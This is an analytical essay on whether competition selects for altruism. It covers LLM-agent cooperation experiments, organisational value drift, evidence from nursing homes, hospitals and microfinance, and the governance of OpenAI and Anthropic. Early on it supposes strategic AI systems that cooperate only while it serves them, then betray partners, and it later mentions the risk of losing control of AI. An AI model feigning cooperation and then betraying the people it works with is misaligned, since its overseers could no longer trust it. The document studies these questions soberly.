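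Millidge says competition favours concern for others only when agents have roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain any one of them. They must also have something to gain from trade, remember how others behaved, communicate well enough to make agreements, and be able to catch and punish cheats. Finally, their computing power must be limited. Someone who can't work out every consequence of a theft does better to follow a rule against stealing, but a mind that could calculate the best moment to betray each partner would not need the rule.

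He doubts that AI systems will meet all these conditions. Differences in power between them could become very large, although he notes that a system would need far more power to overcome all its rivals together than to overcome any one of them. Two AI systems that each want only one thing, such as paper clips or staplers, would have less to trade than two people with many interests. Systems might merge instead of bargaining, or read each other's thoughts so well that cheating becomes impossible. They might then cooperate far more than humans do, but without many of the values that humans developed to keep cheats in check.

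A commenter on the talk objected that Millidge conflates caring about a friend for the friend's own sake with behaving like a friend because it serves one's goals. Someone who starts cooperating for strategic reasons may come to do it out of habit, but people easily drop habits that stop being useful. On this view, a strategic AI system could cooperate as long as cooperation served its goals and betray its partners as soon as it didn't. Someone who appears to be Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but does not do so reliably, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

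Christiano's point about animals and long-range planners strengthens the objection. An animal has to like its friends to keep them, but a planner can keep up a friendship because she sees that it is useful. The neutrality claim therefore applies to the systems in which cooperation gives the least support to caring about others. Among these systems, competition would reward cooperative conduct from altruists and egoists alike, and altruists would gain nothing from their sincerity unless others could detect it.

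### Experiments with AI agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated selection among AI agents. They told six language models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. They then changed the rules. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In others, players could delegate their choice to a mediator or sign contracts that rewarded partners for cooperating. The selection simulation began with equal shares of each model and let the better-scoring ones expand for 1,000 steps. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

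| Rules | Average payoff at the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection therefore pushed the same models in opposite directions depending on the rules. In the single game, it eliminated the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it made cooperation almost universal. A reputation system was much less effective, with average payoffs of 0.32 or 0.23 depending on how much of a partner's history players saw. The researchers could not run the selection test on that system.

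Tewolde and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons the agents gave. The most common were maximising their own payoff and playing the strategic equilibrium. The commenter on Millidge's talk would predict this, but the agents had instructions to act in their own interest. A model's stated reasons also may not be what drives its choices. The results show that selection can spread cooperation without any professed concern for the partner, but not how agents with such concern would have fared.

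Mistakes make cooperation more fragile. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, using three styles of prompt. He put 12 agents in a population and repeatedly replaced one with a copy of a successful one until all had the same attitude, running each set-up 500 times. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggression won more often than it had without errors in all twelve. With the same error rate and eight aggressive agents at the start, aggression won between 52% and 77% of runs, but only two combinations exceeded the roughly 67% expected by chance. Each combination used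 a single set of 75 strategies, so another set might give different results.

Group size matters too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" strategy written by one of three models. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the set-up of others who earned more. The researchers ran each case 100 times for 2,000 generations and averaged the last 100 generations.

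| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. Willis and colleagues think that competition between groups probably explains why small groups had higher welfare in the first and third games. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four will be all Collective, and its members will all do well. A random group of 64 will almost never be all Collective. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because group size also changes the temptation to be selfish. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and split among the whole group.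 A player gets back half of what she contributes in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

Large groups also make it harder to punish a cheater. In a two-player game, an agent can stop helping a partner who cheats, but in a group of 64 it can't do so without also withholding help from everyone else. This may be why Zúñiga Bolívar's pairs usually ended up cooperating while the large groups did not.

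Rivalry between teams can raise cooperation even without selection. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had two teams of three agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They tested three models, running each set-up five times per model. With two of the models, agents cooperated most when they played against both teammates and rivals. The third, Cogito, did not show this pattern, possibly because it understood the game less well. The prompts told agents in the team set-ups to aim for a high group score, which may partly explain the rise in cooperation.

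Such changes may not come from selection at all, because new agents may differ from their parents in a consistent direction. A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes found that generosity rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, but it could not rule out this kind of bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for it. Twenty agents with different instructions answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt ones. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for the length of an answer and ignored mistakes. In the control, which removed and copied agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. Over ten runs, that change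 could not be distinguished from chance, but it was large enough to show why a control is necessary.

The second market favoured short answers because they were cheap, and agents that wrote less also got more sums wrong, though nobody wanted wrong answers. Concern for others could also rise or fall as a side effect of selection for something else. For example, if considerate agents take longer to decide, buyers who pay for speed will drive them out of the market, even though no buyer objects to consideration.

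### People with nothing to offer

All the rules above multiply the benefit of helping by a fraction that measures how much of it comes back. That fraction may be the relatedness of kin, the chance of meeting again, the chance that others will hear about the help, or the tendency of similar individuals to meet. It is usually close to zero when the recipient is a wild animal, a refugee on another continent or a person who will be born in 300 years. Competition can therefore favour loyalty, honesty and generosity towards useful partners without favouring any concern for the powerless. One commenter on Millidge's talk argued that humans have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

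Some help reaches the powerless indirectly. Feelings that evolved to protect one's own children can extend to a stranger's child, because people don't calculate relatedness before they feel pity. Kindness to those who can't repay it may also persuade useful partners that someone is fair, as when a steward who looks after stray dogs attracts more lenders. But lenders reward only the kindness they notice, so an egoist who understands this will look after the dogs where lenders can see it.

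## Why do human organisations lose sight of their purpose as they grow?

Christiano accepts that today's organisations expand most easily when they value growth itself, and that a foundation takes on the values of the people it hires. He offers little evidence for either claim, but economists have studied both problems for decades.

The first problem can arise when a charity's trustees want to open a second office. They have to ask whether the money would save more lives if they spent it on malaria nets, while managers who only want a bigger company can skip that question. The trustees also find it hard to judge proposals, because a manager who wants more staff to advance her career will give the same reasons as one who wants to save lives.

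### How hiring dilutes values

In an illustrative model of the second problem, a charity with 100 staff hires 25 more at random from a hiring pool, and everyone has an equal say in what it does. The original staff are now 80% of the total, so the gap between the charity's values and the pool's is 80% of what it was under the founders. If the charity grows by a quarter in every round, the gap falls to 33% of its original size after five rounds and 11% after ten.

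By then the charity has 9.3 times as many staff, but the founders' distinctive values have no more influence than at the start. The original 100 people still hold those values, and everyone else acts as the average person in the pool would. A charity that never grows can drift just as fast if it replaces a fifth of its staff in each round, because it also keeps only 80% of the gap each time.

Careful recruitment slows the loss, but how much it helps depends on the standard recruiters use. If they hire people whose values are halfway between the pool's and the founders', 55% of the original gap between the staff's values and the pool's remains after ten rounds, and it never falls below half. If they hire people halfway between the pool and the current staff, the standard slips a little in every round, so only 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

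The model probably exaggerates the drift in real organisations, because founders have more influence than new clerks, and newcomers adopt some of their colleagues' values. But it assumes that staff use their influence only to promote their moral views, when they also have their careers and comfort to look after.

### When managers gain from size

People who act on behalf of others have aims of their own, and those they act for can't fully watch or control them. Economists call this the agency problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976) define agency costs in *Theory of the Firm* and relate them to the separation between owning a firm and controlling it. A manager who owns the whole firm bears the full cost of a grander office. If she has sold 90% of the shares, she bears only a tenth of it. A charity has no owners, and the people it helps usually can't dismiss its managers.

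Managers can also use an organisation's money to make it larger. William Baumol claimed in 1959 that managers pursue growth in sales. Shleifer and Vishny cite him in *Management entrenchment* and suggest that growth makes a manager harder to replace. For example, a chief executive who is slightly better at running railways than her likely successors might earn a small railway $2 million a year more than they would. If she makes the railway ten times as large, the difference could be $20 million, and the owners will tolerate much more from her before replacing her. Robin Marris, who also thought that managers want growth, argued in the 1960s that the threat of takeover limits how far they pursue it. If they give up too much profit for size, the share price falls until a bidder can buy the company cheaply and replace them.

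Jensen (1986) argues in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that the temptation is greatest in firms with large free cash flow, the cash left over after a firm has funded every project that earns more than the cost of capital. Shareholders would do better to receive this money and invest it elsewhere. But managers who keep it control more resources and can fund their next project without having to persuade investors.

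Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, bringing in a great deal of cash. People then used less oil, which left the industry with more refineries and reserves than it needed. Its managers kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimates of the value of what they found ranged from under 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen counts these purchases among the least successful of the decade and attributes this partly to bad luck.

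The evidence shows waste more clearly than motive. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more spending on exploration, so investors thought the spending unwise. The managers may have wanted larger companies, or they may have expected oil prices to keep rising. Either way, they could keep spending only because they already controlled the money.

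Jensen's remedy is debt. Managers can go back on a promise of higher dividends, but if they borrow money to buy back shares and then miss a loan payment, the lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. The debt therefore forces managers to pay out cash they might have wasted on growth.

This is a problem for patient altruists, because a foundation that invests everything for a century before spending will hold a vast amount of free cash, controlled by trustees its founder never met. If the founder forces them to pay the money out, she protects it from them but loses the growth she was waiting for. The firms in Dutta and Radner's model that last for ever by letting their reserves grow have the same problem.

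Competition pushes prices close to cost, which leaves managers less money to waste but also less to spend on acting ethically.

Government departments have no shares for a bidder to buy. David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, summarises William Niskanen's model of how their officials behave. In this model, controlling more money makes an official more important, so she wants the largest budget she can get. The legislature knows what her department's work is worth but not what it costs. She therefore proposes the largest programme that costs slightly less than it is worth, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

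Suppose, for example, that *Q* parks are worth (20*Q* − *Q*²/2) million dollars to the legislature and that each park costs $10 million.

| | Value | True cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parks | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| 20 parks | $200 million | $200 million | 0 |

The legislature would do best with 10 parks. If the official can convince the legislature that 10 parks would cost $150 million, it has no reason to prefer 10 to 20, and her department ends up twice the ideal size. This result requires that the legislature have no other way to learn the costs. It also assumes that officials want size above everything else, but some would rather have a department that is easy to manage.

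An organisation can also come to serve its own survival, which may require caution rather than growth. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels described how this happened in the socialist parties of his day, particularly in Germany. Thousands of members can't meet to decide every question, so they leave most decisions to full-time officials. The officials learn more about the party's business than the members know, and they depend on the party for their living. They then avoid confrontations that might destroy the party, even when its original aims require confrontation.

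Selection could reinforce this kind of drift, because a party whose leaders put its survival first may outlast one whose leaders risk its survival for the cause.

### Banning anyone from taking the profits

One way to protect an organisation's purpose is to prevent the people in charge from getting rich by abandoning it. A non-profit can earn more than it spends, but it can't distribute the surplus to those who control it. Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this rule helps when ordinary contracts fail to protect customers or donors. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance can't easily prove in court that the teachers it then hired weren't good enough.

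*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) shows that a completely selfish founder might choose to give up the right to profits. In the model, she collects fees before choosing a level of quality that no court can verify. If she runs a non-profit, she can spend the surplus only on benefits such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less to her than cash. She therefore gains less by cutting quality, and customers pay more because they know this.

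Suppose the founder of a nursery values each dollar of such benefits at 50 cents. After the parents have paid, she could save $10,000 by hiring cheaper teachers, but the damage to her reputation would hurt her as much as losing $6,000. She will hire them if she can keep the $10,000. If she can spend it only on benefits, the saving is worth $5,000 to her, so she will hire the better teachers.

| | Ordinary firm | Non-profit |
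|---|---|---|
| Fees parents will pay | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of running the nursery | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Surplus | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Damage to her reputation | $6,000 | 0 |
| What she gains overall | $4,000 | $10,000 |

The non-profit is better for her even though she doesn't care about the children, so non-profit status is weak evidence that a founder is altruistic. Glaeser and Shleifer do find that, under certain conditions, founders who care more about quality have more reason to choose non-profit status. The promise also has to be hard to undo. American hospitals sometimes convert from non-profits into companies, but the law limits what they can then do with the profits.

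*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the claim that non-profits are generally more trustworthy. It argues that comparing what the two kinds of manager would gain from cheating is a mistake. Such a comparison can mislead because each manager's choice depends on whether her own gain exceeds her own loss. In the nursery example, if the head of the non-profit had only $4,000 of reputation to lose, she would also hire the cheaper teachers, since the saving is worth $5,000 to her.

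Even where the ban on distributing profits protects quality, it slows growth. A non-profit can't sell shares, because nobody would buy a share that can never pay a dividend. If a non-profit hospital and a company both reinvest 5% of their capital each year, and the company raises another 5% by selling shares, the hospital will be 2.7 times its original size after 20 years and the company 6.7 times. The ban is also least attractive to founders where growth would be easiest. If parents in the example would pay $20,000 more for either kind of nursery, the founder would gain $24,000 from the firm and only $20,000 from the non-profit, so she would choose the firm.

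Donations can replace some of the missing capital, but they tend to fall as an organisation gets richer. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, donors give because extra money makes a non-profit's manager less tempted to cut quality. If she already has plenty, a donation changes little, and each dollar from another source reduces donations by a dollar. City Year, an American youth service organisation, initially struggled to find private donors, apparently because it already received large public grants. Glaeser and Shleifer think this may be why some well-endowed non-profits deliberately keep themselves short of cash.

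### Hiring people who believe in the work

Staff who share an organisation's purpose need less watching and less pay. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model a leader who hires someone to carry out a project. Its success is worth π to the leader and θ to the employee, apart from any pay. The leader can't see how hard the employee works, so she offers a bonus *b* for success. The employee chooses a level of effort, which equals the project's chance of succeeding:

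effort = b + θ

If the employee has no better job to go to and values success less than the leader does, the leader's best bonus is

b = (π − θ)/2

Suppose π is 0.6. An employee who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3, and the project succeeds 30% of the time. An employee who also cares about the result (θ = 0.3) gets a bonus of 0.15, but the project succeeds 45% of the time. If an employee cares as much as the leader does, the leader doesn't need to offer a bonus.

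Hiring people who share the mission helps to prevent value drift as well as low effort, since they are less likely to change the organisation's purpose. An organisation can also promote from within and appoint trustees who will defend its aims. But all this takes time. If one applicant in twenty shares the mission, a charity that wants 50 new staff has to find 1,000 applicants, and promoting from within limits how quickly it can open new offices. Once it runs out of committed applicants, it has to hire others and pay them the larger bonus. When pay rises in the rest of the economy, it may have to pay even committed staff more to keep them.

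Committed staff can prevent drift, but they can also stop an organisation from improving, because they may be attached to its methods as well as its aims. A charity's leader might discover a better programme, whose success would be worth more to her (π rises from 0.6 to 0.7). If the staff care less about it (θ falls from 0.3 to 0.1), it will succeed only 40% of the time and she will have to pay twice the bonus, so she does better to keep the old programme. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an organisation adopts a change only if it raises the sum of π and θ, which they suggest could explain why public bodies resist innovation.

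Besley and Ghatak expect organisations with their own money to be more productive, because donors with different aims can attach conditions that discourage staff. Jensen's argument suggests a different view of endowments, because the managers he describes waste money when they don't have to ask anyone for it. Which danger is greater depends on whether the people inside an organisation or its funders are more faithful to its purpose. A founder who endows a charity for centuries has to guess which group that will be, since its future staff and funders have not been born.

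### Does drift favour selfishness?

Hiring from the general population makes an organisation less altruistic only if it starts out more altruistic than the people it hires. In the Price equation, this change is part of the transmission term and can be positive or negative. For example, a charity might score 1 on altruism, a firm 0 and the pool they both hire from 0.2. If each round of hiring leaves 80% of the gap between an organisation's score and the pool's, then after ten rounds the charity scores 0.29 and the firm 0.18. If the two have equal influence, average altruism falls from 0.5 to 0.23. But if charities hold a tenth of all influence and firms hold the rest, average altruism rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

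Drift of this kind also weakens selection by making organisations more alike. The difference in altruism between the charity and the firm has shrunk from 1 to 0.11, so with equal shares the variance is about 1% of what it was. Selection would then have little effect on altruism, even if ruthless organisations grew much faster than kind ones. Organisations that copied their values exactly, as automated systems might, would not have this protection against selection for ruthlessness.

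An organisation's mission can drift towards the average without anyone cheating or making a mistake. In one version of Besley and Ghatak's model, the leader and the employee disagree about what the mission should be, and the leader can commit to a mission before work begins. Her best choice is a mission halfway between their ideals, because the employee then works harder for less pay. This compromise brings the mission closer to an ordinary employee's ideals, whether the leader is saintly or fanatical. Hiring people who already share the leader's ideals prevents the drift equally well in both cases.

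The agency problem weakens altruism more than selfishness. It frustrates selfish owners as well as altruistic founders, since the shareholders in the oil companies Jensen described wanted money and got unprofitable exploration. But managers who divert a firm's profits to their own pay and status replace one selfish aim with another, whereas managers who do the same in a charity reduce the influence of altruism.

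Profit also has an advantage because it is easy to measure. A company can reward its managers with shares, so that they make money for shareholders without having to care about them, and it can hire anyone who responds to pay. A donor who wants fewer children to die of malaria has no equivalent of a share to offer. If she pays for each net delivered, she may get nets that nobody uses. She has to find people who care about the children, and there are fewer of them than people who respond to pay. Any measurable aim has this advantage, whether it is selfish or altruistic. A ruler who wants future generations to revere him has a selfish aim, but it is hard to measure, so he too has to rely on people who believe in it.

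## What does the record of charities, firms and AI companies show?

A charity hospital that competes with companies might lose its patients to them, which would reduce altruism through selection. It might instead keep its patients but come to put profit ahead of care, which would reduce altruism through transmission. Or it might keep both its patients and its original purpose. Selection and transmission need separate evidence, though people often take evidence of one as evidence of the other. Worse care under a new owner doesn't show that kinder hospitals lose patients, and a charity that survives may no longer help anyone.

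Researchers can't observe an organisation's purpose directly, so they compare staffing, costs and deaths, which also depend on who the patients are and how much money the organisation has.

### Nursing homes under new owners

Private equity firms raise money from investors, buy companies and usually try to sell them at a profit within a few years. They owned less than 1% of American skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

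Comparing death rates before and after these purchases can mislead, because the new owners may admit healthier patients. Suppose half of a home's patients are frail and have a 20% chance of dying within a given period, while the other half have a 10% chance. Overall, 15% die. Then a new owner gives only a quarter of the places to frail patients, and worse care raises everyone's risk by 11%, to 22.2% for frail patients and 11.1% for the rest. The overall death rate still falls, to 13.9%.

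Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, used the records of individual patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and found that private equity ownership brought in lower-risk patients. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), describes the method, which compares each nursing home before and after its purchase and uses distance to account for the change in patients. People tend to choose a home nearby, so living close to a home owned by private equity makes a patient more likely to enter it, but shouldn't make her any more or less ill.

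With this correction, private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing, patients' well-being and compliance with care standards all declined, which helps explain the additional deaths. The 11% applies to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients.

This is good evidence that a stronger profit motive can hurt people who can't easily judge what they are buying. It is weaker evidence about charities that lose their purpose, because many of the purchases probably replaced one profit-seeking owner with another. More than two thirds of American nursing homes are run for profit, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021).

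*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared only for-profit nursing homes, 302 that private equity firms had bought and 9,562 others. The purchases were associated with higher costs, more emergency department visits and more hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often keep under control.

Tradeoffs also mentions ample earlier research that found for-profit nursing homes to be of lower quality than non-profit ones, but non-profits may differ in their locations and patients as well as their aims. The evidence on private equity is thin too. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for studies of private equity's effect on nursing homes. Only 12 of the 343 articles they found met their criteria.

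### Hospitals and dialysis clinics

Hospitals that change from non-profit to for-profit status offer a more direct test. In a 2014 study, Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 American hospitals that had become for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that had not. The converted hospitals improved their profit margins, but the researchers found no difference in death rates, measured quality or the proportion of poor patients. A few years of data can't rule out slower changes, and some of the hospitals had been public rather than charitable. Still, this result counts against the idea that a hospital's conduct always worsens once its owners can take the profits.

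Comparisons of existing hospitals are mixed. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals called their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54% in non-profits. The for-profit hospitals also had substantially higher margins, so they could probably have afforded more nurses. But they were less likely to be large or major teaching hospitals, and the staffing figures are based on nurses' opinions.

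*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that 6.26% of heart-attack patients in for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53% in non-profits. The first stay cost about $4,300 less at the for-profits, but more of their patients were readmitted within 30 days. The small difference in deaths could come from differences between the patients, and a hospital can save money on the first stay in ways that lead to a second.

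Private equity's effects have also varied by type of care. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a study of Medicare patients in which adverse events such as falls and infections rose by 25.4%, relative to other hospitals, after private equity firms bought the patients' hospitals. But *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no clinically meaningful change in hospital stays after such firms bought primary care practices, and emergency department visits fell slightly. That study covered traditional Medicare patients and couldn't detect harm that never leads to a hospital visit.

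Kidney dialysis shows how much these comparisons can depend on researchers' adjustments. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* compares 366,011 patients at for-profit clinics with 34,029 at non-profits. In the table, a ratio below 1 means non-profit patients were hospitalized less often.

| What the comparison takes into account | Hospital admissions at non-profits relative to for-profits |
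|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 |
| Age, race, sex and time on dialysis | 0.96 |
| Also region and how long the clinic has had its owner | 0.98 |
| Also how patients were first connected to the machine, and whether they saw a kidney specialist beforehand | 1.00 |

The apparent advantage of non-profits disappears by the last row. Clinics don't control whether a patient saw a specialist before starting dialysis, so it makes sense to adjust for it. But the last row also leaves out 37% of the patients, presumably because their records were incomplete, and this may have changed the result.

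*Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* likewise found similar death rates at the two kinds of clinic for 1998 to 2003, although an earlier national study had found higher mortality at for-profit clinics. Fewer patients at the for-profit clinics were on the waiting list for a transplant. A clinic loses a paying customer when a patient receives a new kidney, but the study can't show that this caused the difference.

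When clinics run by charities and companies get the same results, the companies may be treating patients as well as charities do, or competition may have made the charities behave like companies. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by comparing the clinics at only one point in time. They would need to know how the charities behaved before the companies arrived.

### Do non-profits lose ground?

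For-profit clinics treated 91% of the patients in the large dialysis study, and companies run most nursing homes, but American non-profit hospitals still outnumber for-profit ones. The theory of non-profits predicts that they grow more slowly than companies because they can't sell shares. Dialysis and nursing homes fit that prediction, but market share at one date doesn't show whether companies grew faster, bought their rivals or entered the market first. Public payment rules and tax exemptions also affect which providers can afford to stay in the market.

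Private equity's share of nursing facilities rose from under 1% to 9%, largely through purchases. If the seller was a charity, altruists lost influence over that home but kept the money from the sale. If the seller was another company, the purchase hardly changed how much altruists controlled.

A charity may also leave a market for good reasons. If companies come to offer adequate dialysis, a charity that wants to do as much good as possible might sell its clinics and spend the money on malaria nets. In figures for the dialysis industry alone, its market share would fall to zero and this would look like a defeat, even though the charity had kept its purpose and moved its influence elsewhere.

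### Lenders that began as charities

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks consider too poor. Many began as charities and became companies to raise more money. The best-known case is Compartamos in Mexico, which started as a charity in 1990 and became a company in 2000. By 2006 its borrowers had increased from about 60,000 to more than 600,000. In 2007 its owners sold about $450 million of shares to the public.

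Borrowers were paying around 100% interest a year, including tax. The lender's defenders argued that high profits would attract capital into the industry, so that many more poor people could borrow. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, replied that people had created microcredit to fight moneylenders, not to become them. Both sides could point to the tenfold growth in borrowers. An altruist who expands in order to help more people would have welcomed it as much as an owner who wanted only profit.

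*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), by Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, examined eleven years of data on lenders in many countries. It treated a rise in the average loan as a sign that a lender was moving to richer customers. Average loans had not grown in the industry as a whole, and lenders had not shifted towards cities. However, larger loans tended to go with higher profits per loan and with higher costs.

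The result weighs against a general loss of purpose, but loan size is a rough measure. A borrower whose shop does well may ask for a larger loan, which would look like drift even though the lender had succeeded. A lender can also keep making small loans to poor customers while charging them more.

### Firms owned by foundations

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. The Carlsberg Foundation, set up in 1876 to support science, has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since the 1880s. Such a foundation has no owners, so nobody can sell it, and it can refuse any bid for the company.

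Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other Danish firms. This fits Dutta and Radner's model, in which firms last by keeping reserves that a profit-maximising owner would withdraw. It also suggests that a takeover market need not eliminate cautious firms if their owners never have to sell.

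Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already large and stable. If so, some of the difference in survival would have existed anyway. More importantly for altruism, many Danish foundations must preserve the company as well as donate. A firm that survives for a century under such a charter has kept its purpose, but that purpose was partly its own survival. The study supports the claim that an organisation can be patient for generations, but does not show how much of that patience benefits other people.

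### OpenAI from charity to company

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015. Its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole and would work without needing to earn a return. By 2019 they expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so they created a profit-making arm under the charity's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. At least by its own account, OpenAI was expanding as a means to its charitable goal, and it accepted investors because a charity couldn't raise enough without them.

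The arrangement was tested on 17 November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the staff revolted and investors applied pressure until Altman returned four days later and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety, so this was not simply a contest between purpose and profit. But it showed that the board's legal power to dismiss Altman didn't enable it to keep the staff from leaving or the investors from withdrawing their funding.

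In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

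Growth has given the charity far more resources. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reports that OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from investors in a deal that could value it above $1.4 trillion. At that price, the charity's 26% stake would be worth about $364 billion before any dilution, compared with the $1 billion that donors pledged in 2015. If altruism means resources that will eventually go to others, the expansion looks like an enormous success. But OpenAI was also meant to ensure that AI is developed safely, and if growth makes that less likely, the charity could not make up for it by giving money away later.

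Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker quotes, thinks the 2025 agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mostly handing out grants. She also worries that many people sit on both the charity's and the company's boards, and that the potential profits may sway them. OpenAI has partly addressed this by keeping the chair of the safety committee off the company's board. Altman or someone he designates still makes the initial decision about whether a model is safe to release.

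Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, and the foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it responds well to the challenge. He wants outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify.

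A critic responding to a copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong argues that AI companies have captured much of the work on AI safety, and that ties to OpenAI have led researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with less integrity. On this view, altruists who join an organisation to change its aims may end up changing their own.

### Anthropic's trust and its promises

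Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial interest in the company, so that the trust's members would have less reason to put profit ahead of that purpose.

The trust's share lets it elect four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). However, Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the fourth director, who would give the trust its majority, needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The founders and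 employees together can also overrule the trust, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus.

The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can act only by choosing directors. The trustees' values therefore matter, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement a gamble on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees. The trust has since added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to running a company properly but less suited to judging the dangers of AI.

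Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the safety policy containing that promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The altruistic argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses influence over the technology and the danger remains. But a pause would also hurt the company most when competition is close, so the promise no longer applied when it would have been hardest to keep.

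Outsiders can't tell from this decision whether Anthropic's values had changed. A company that cared only about safety might have dropped the pledge because it had come to think that pausing alone would not help, but one that had come to care more about its own position could have dropped it and given the same reason.

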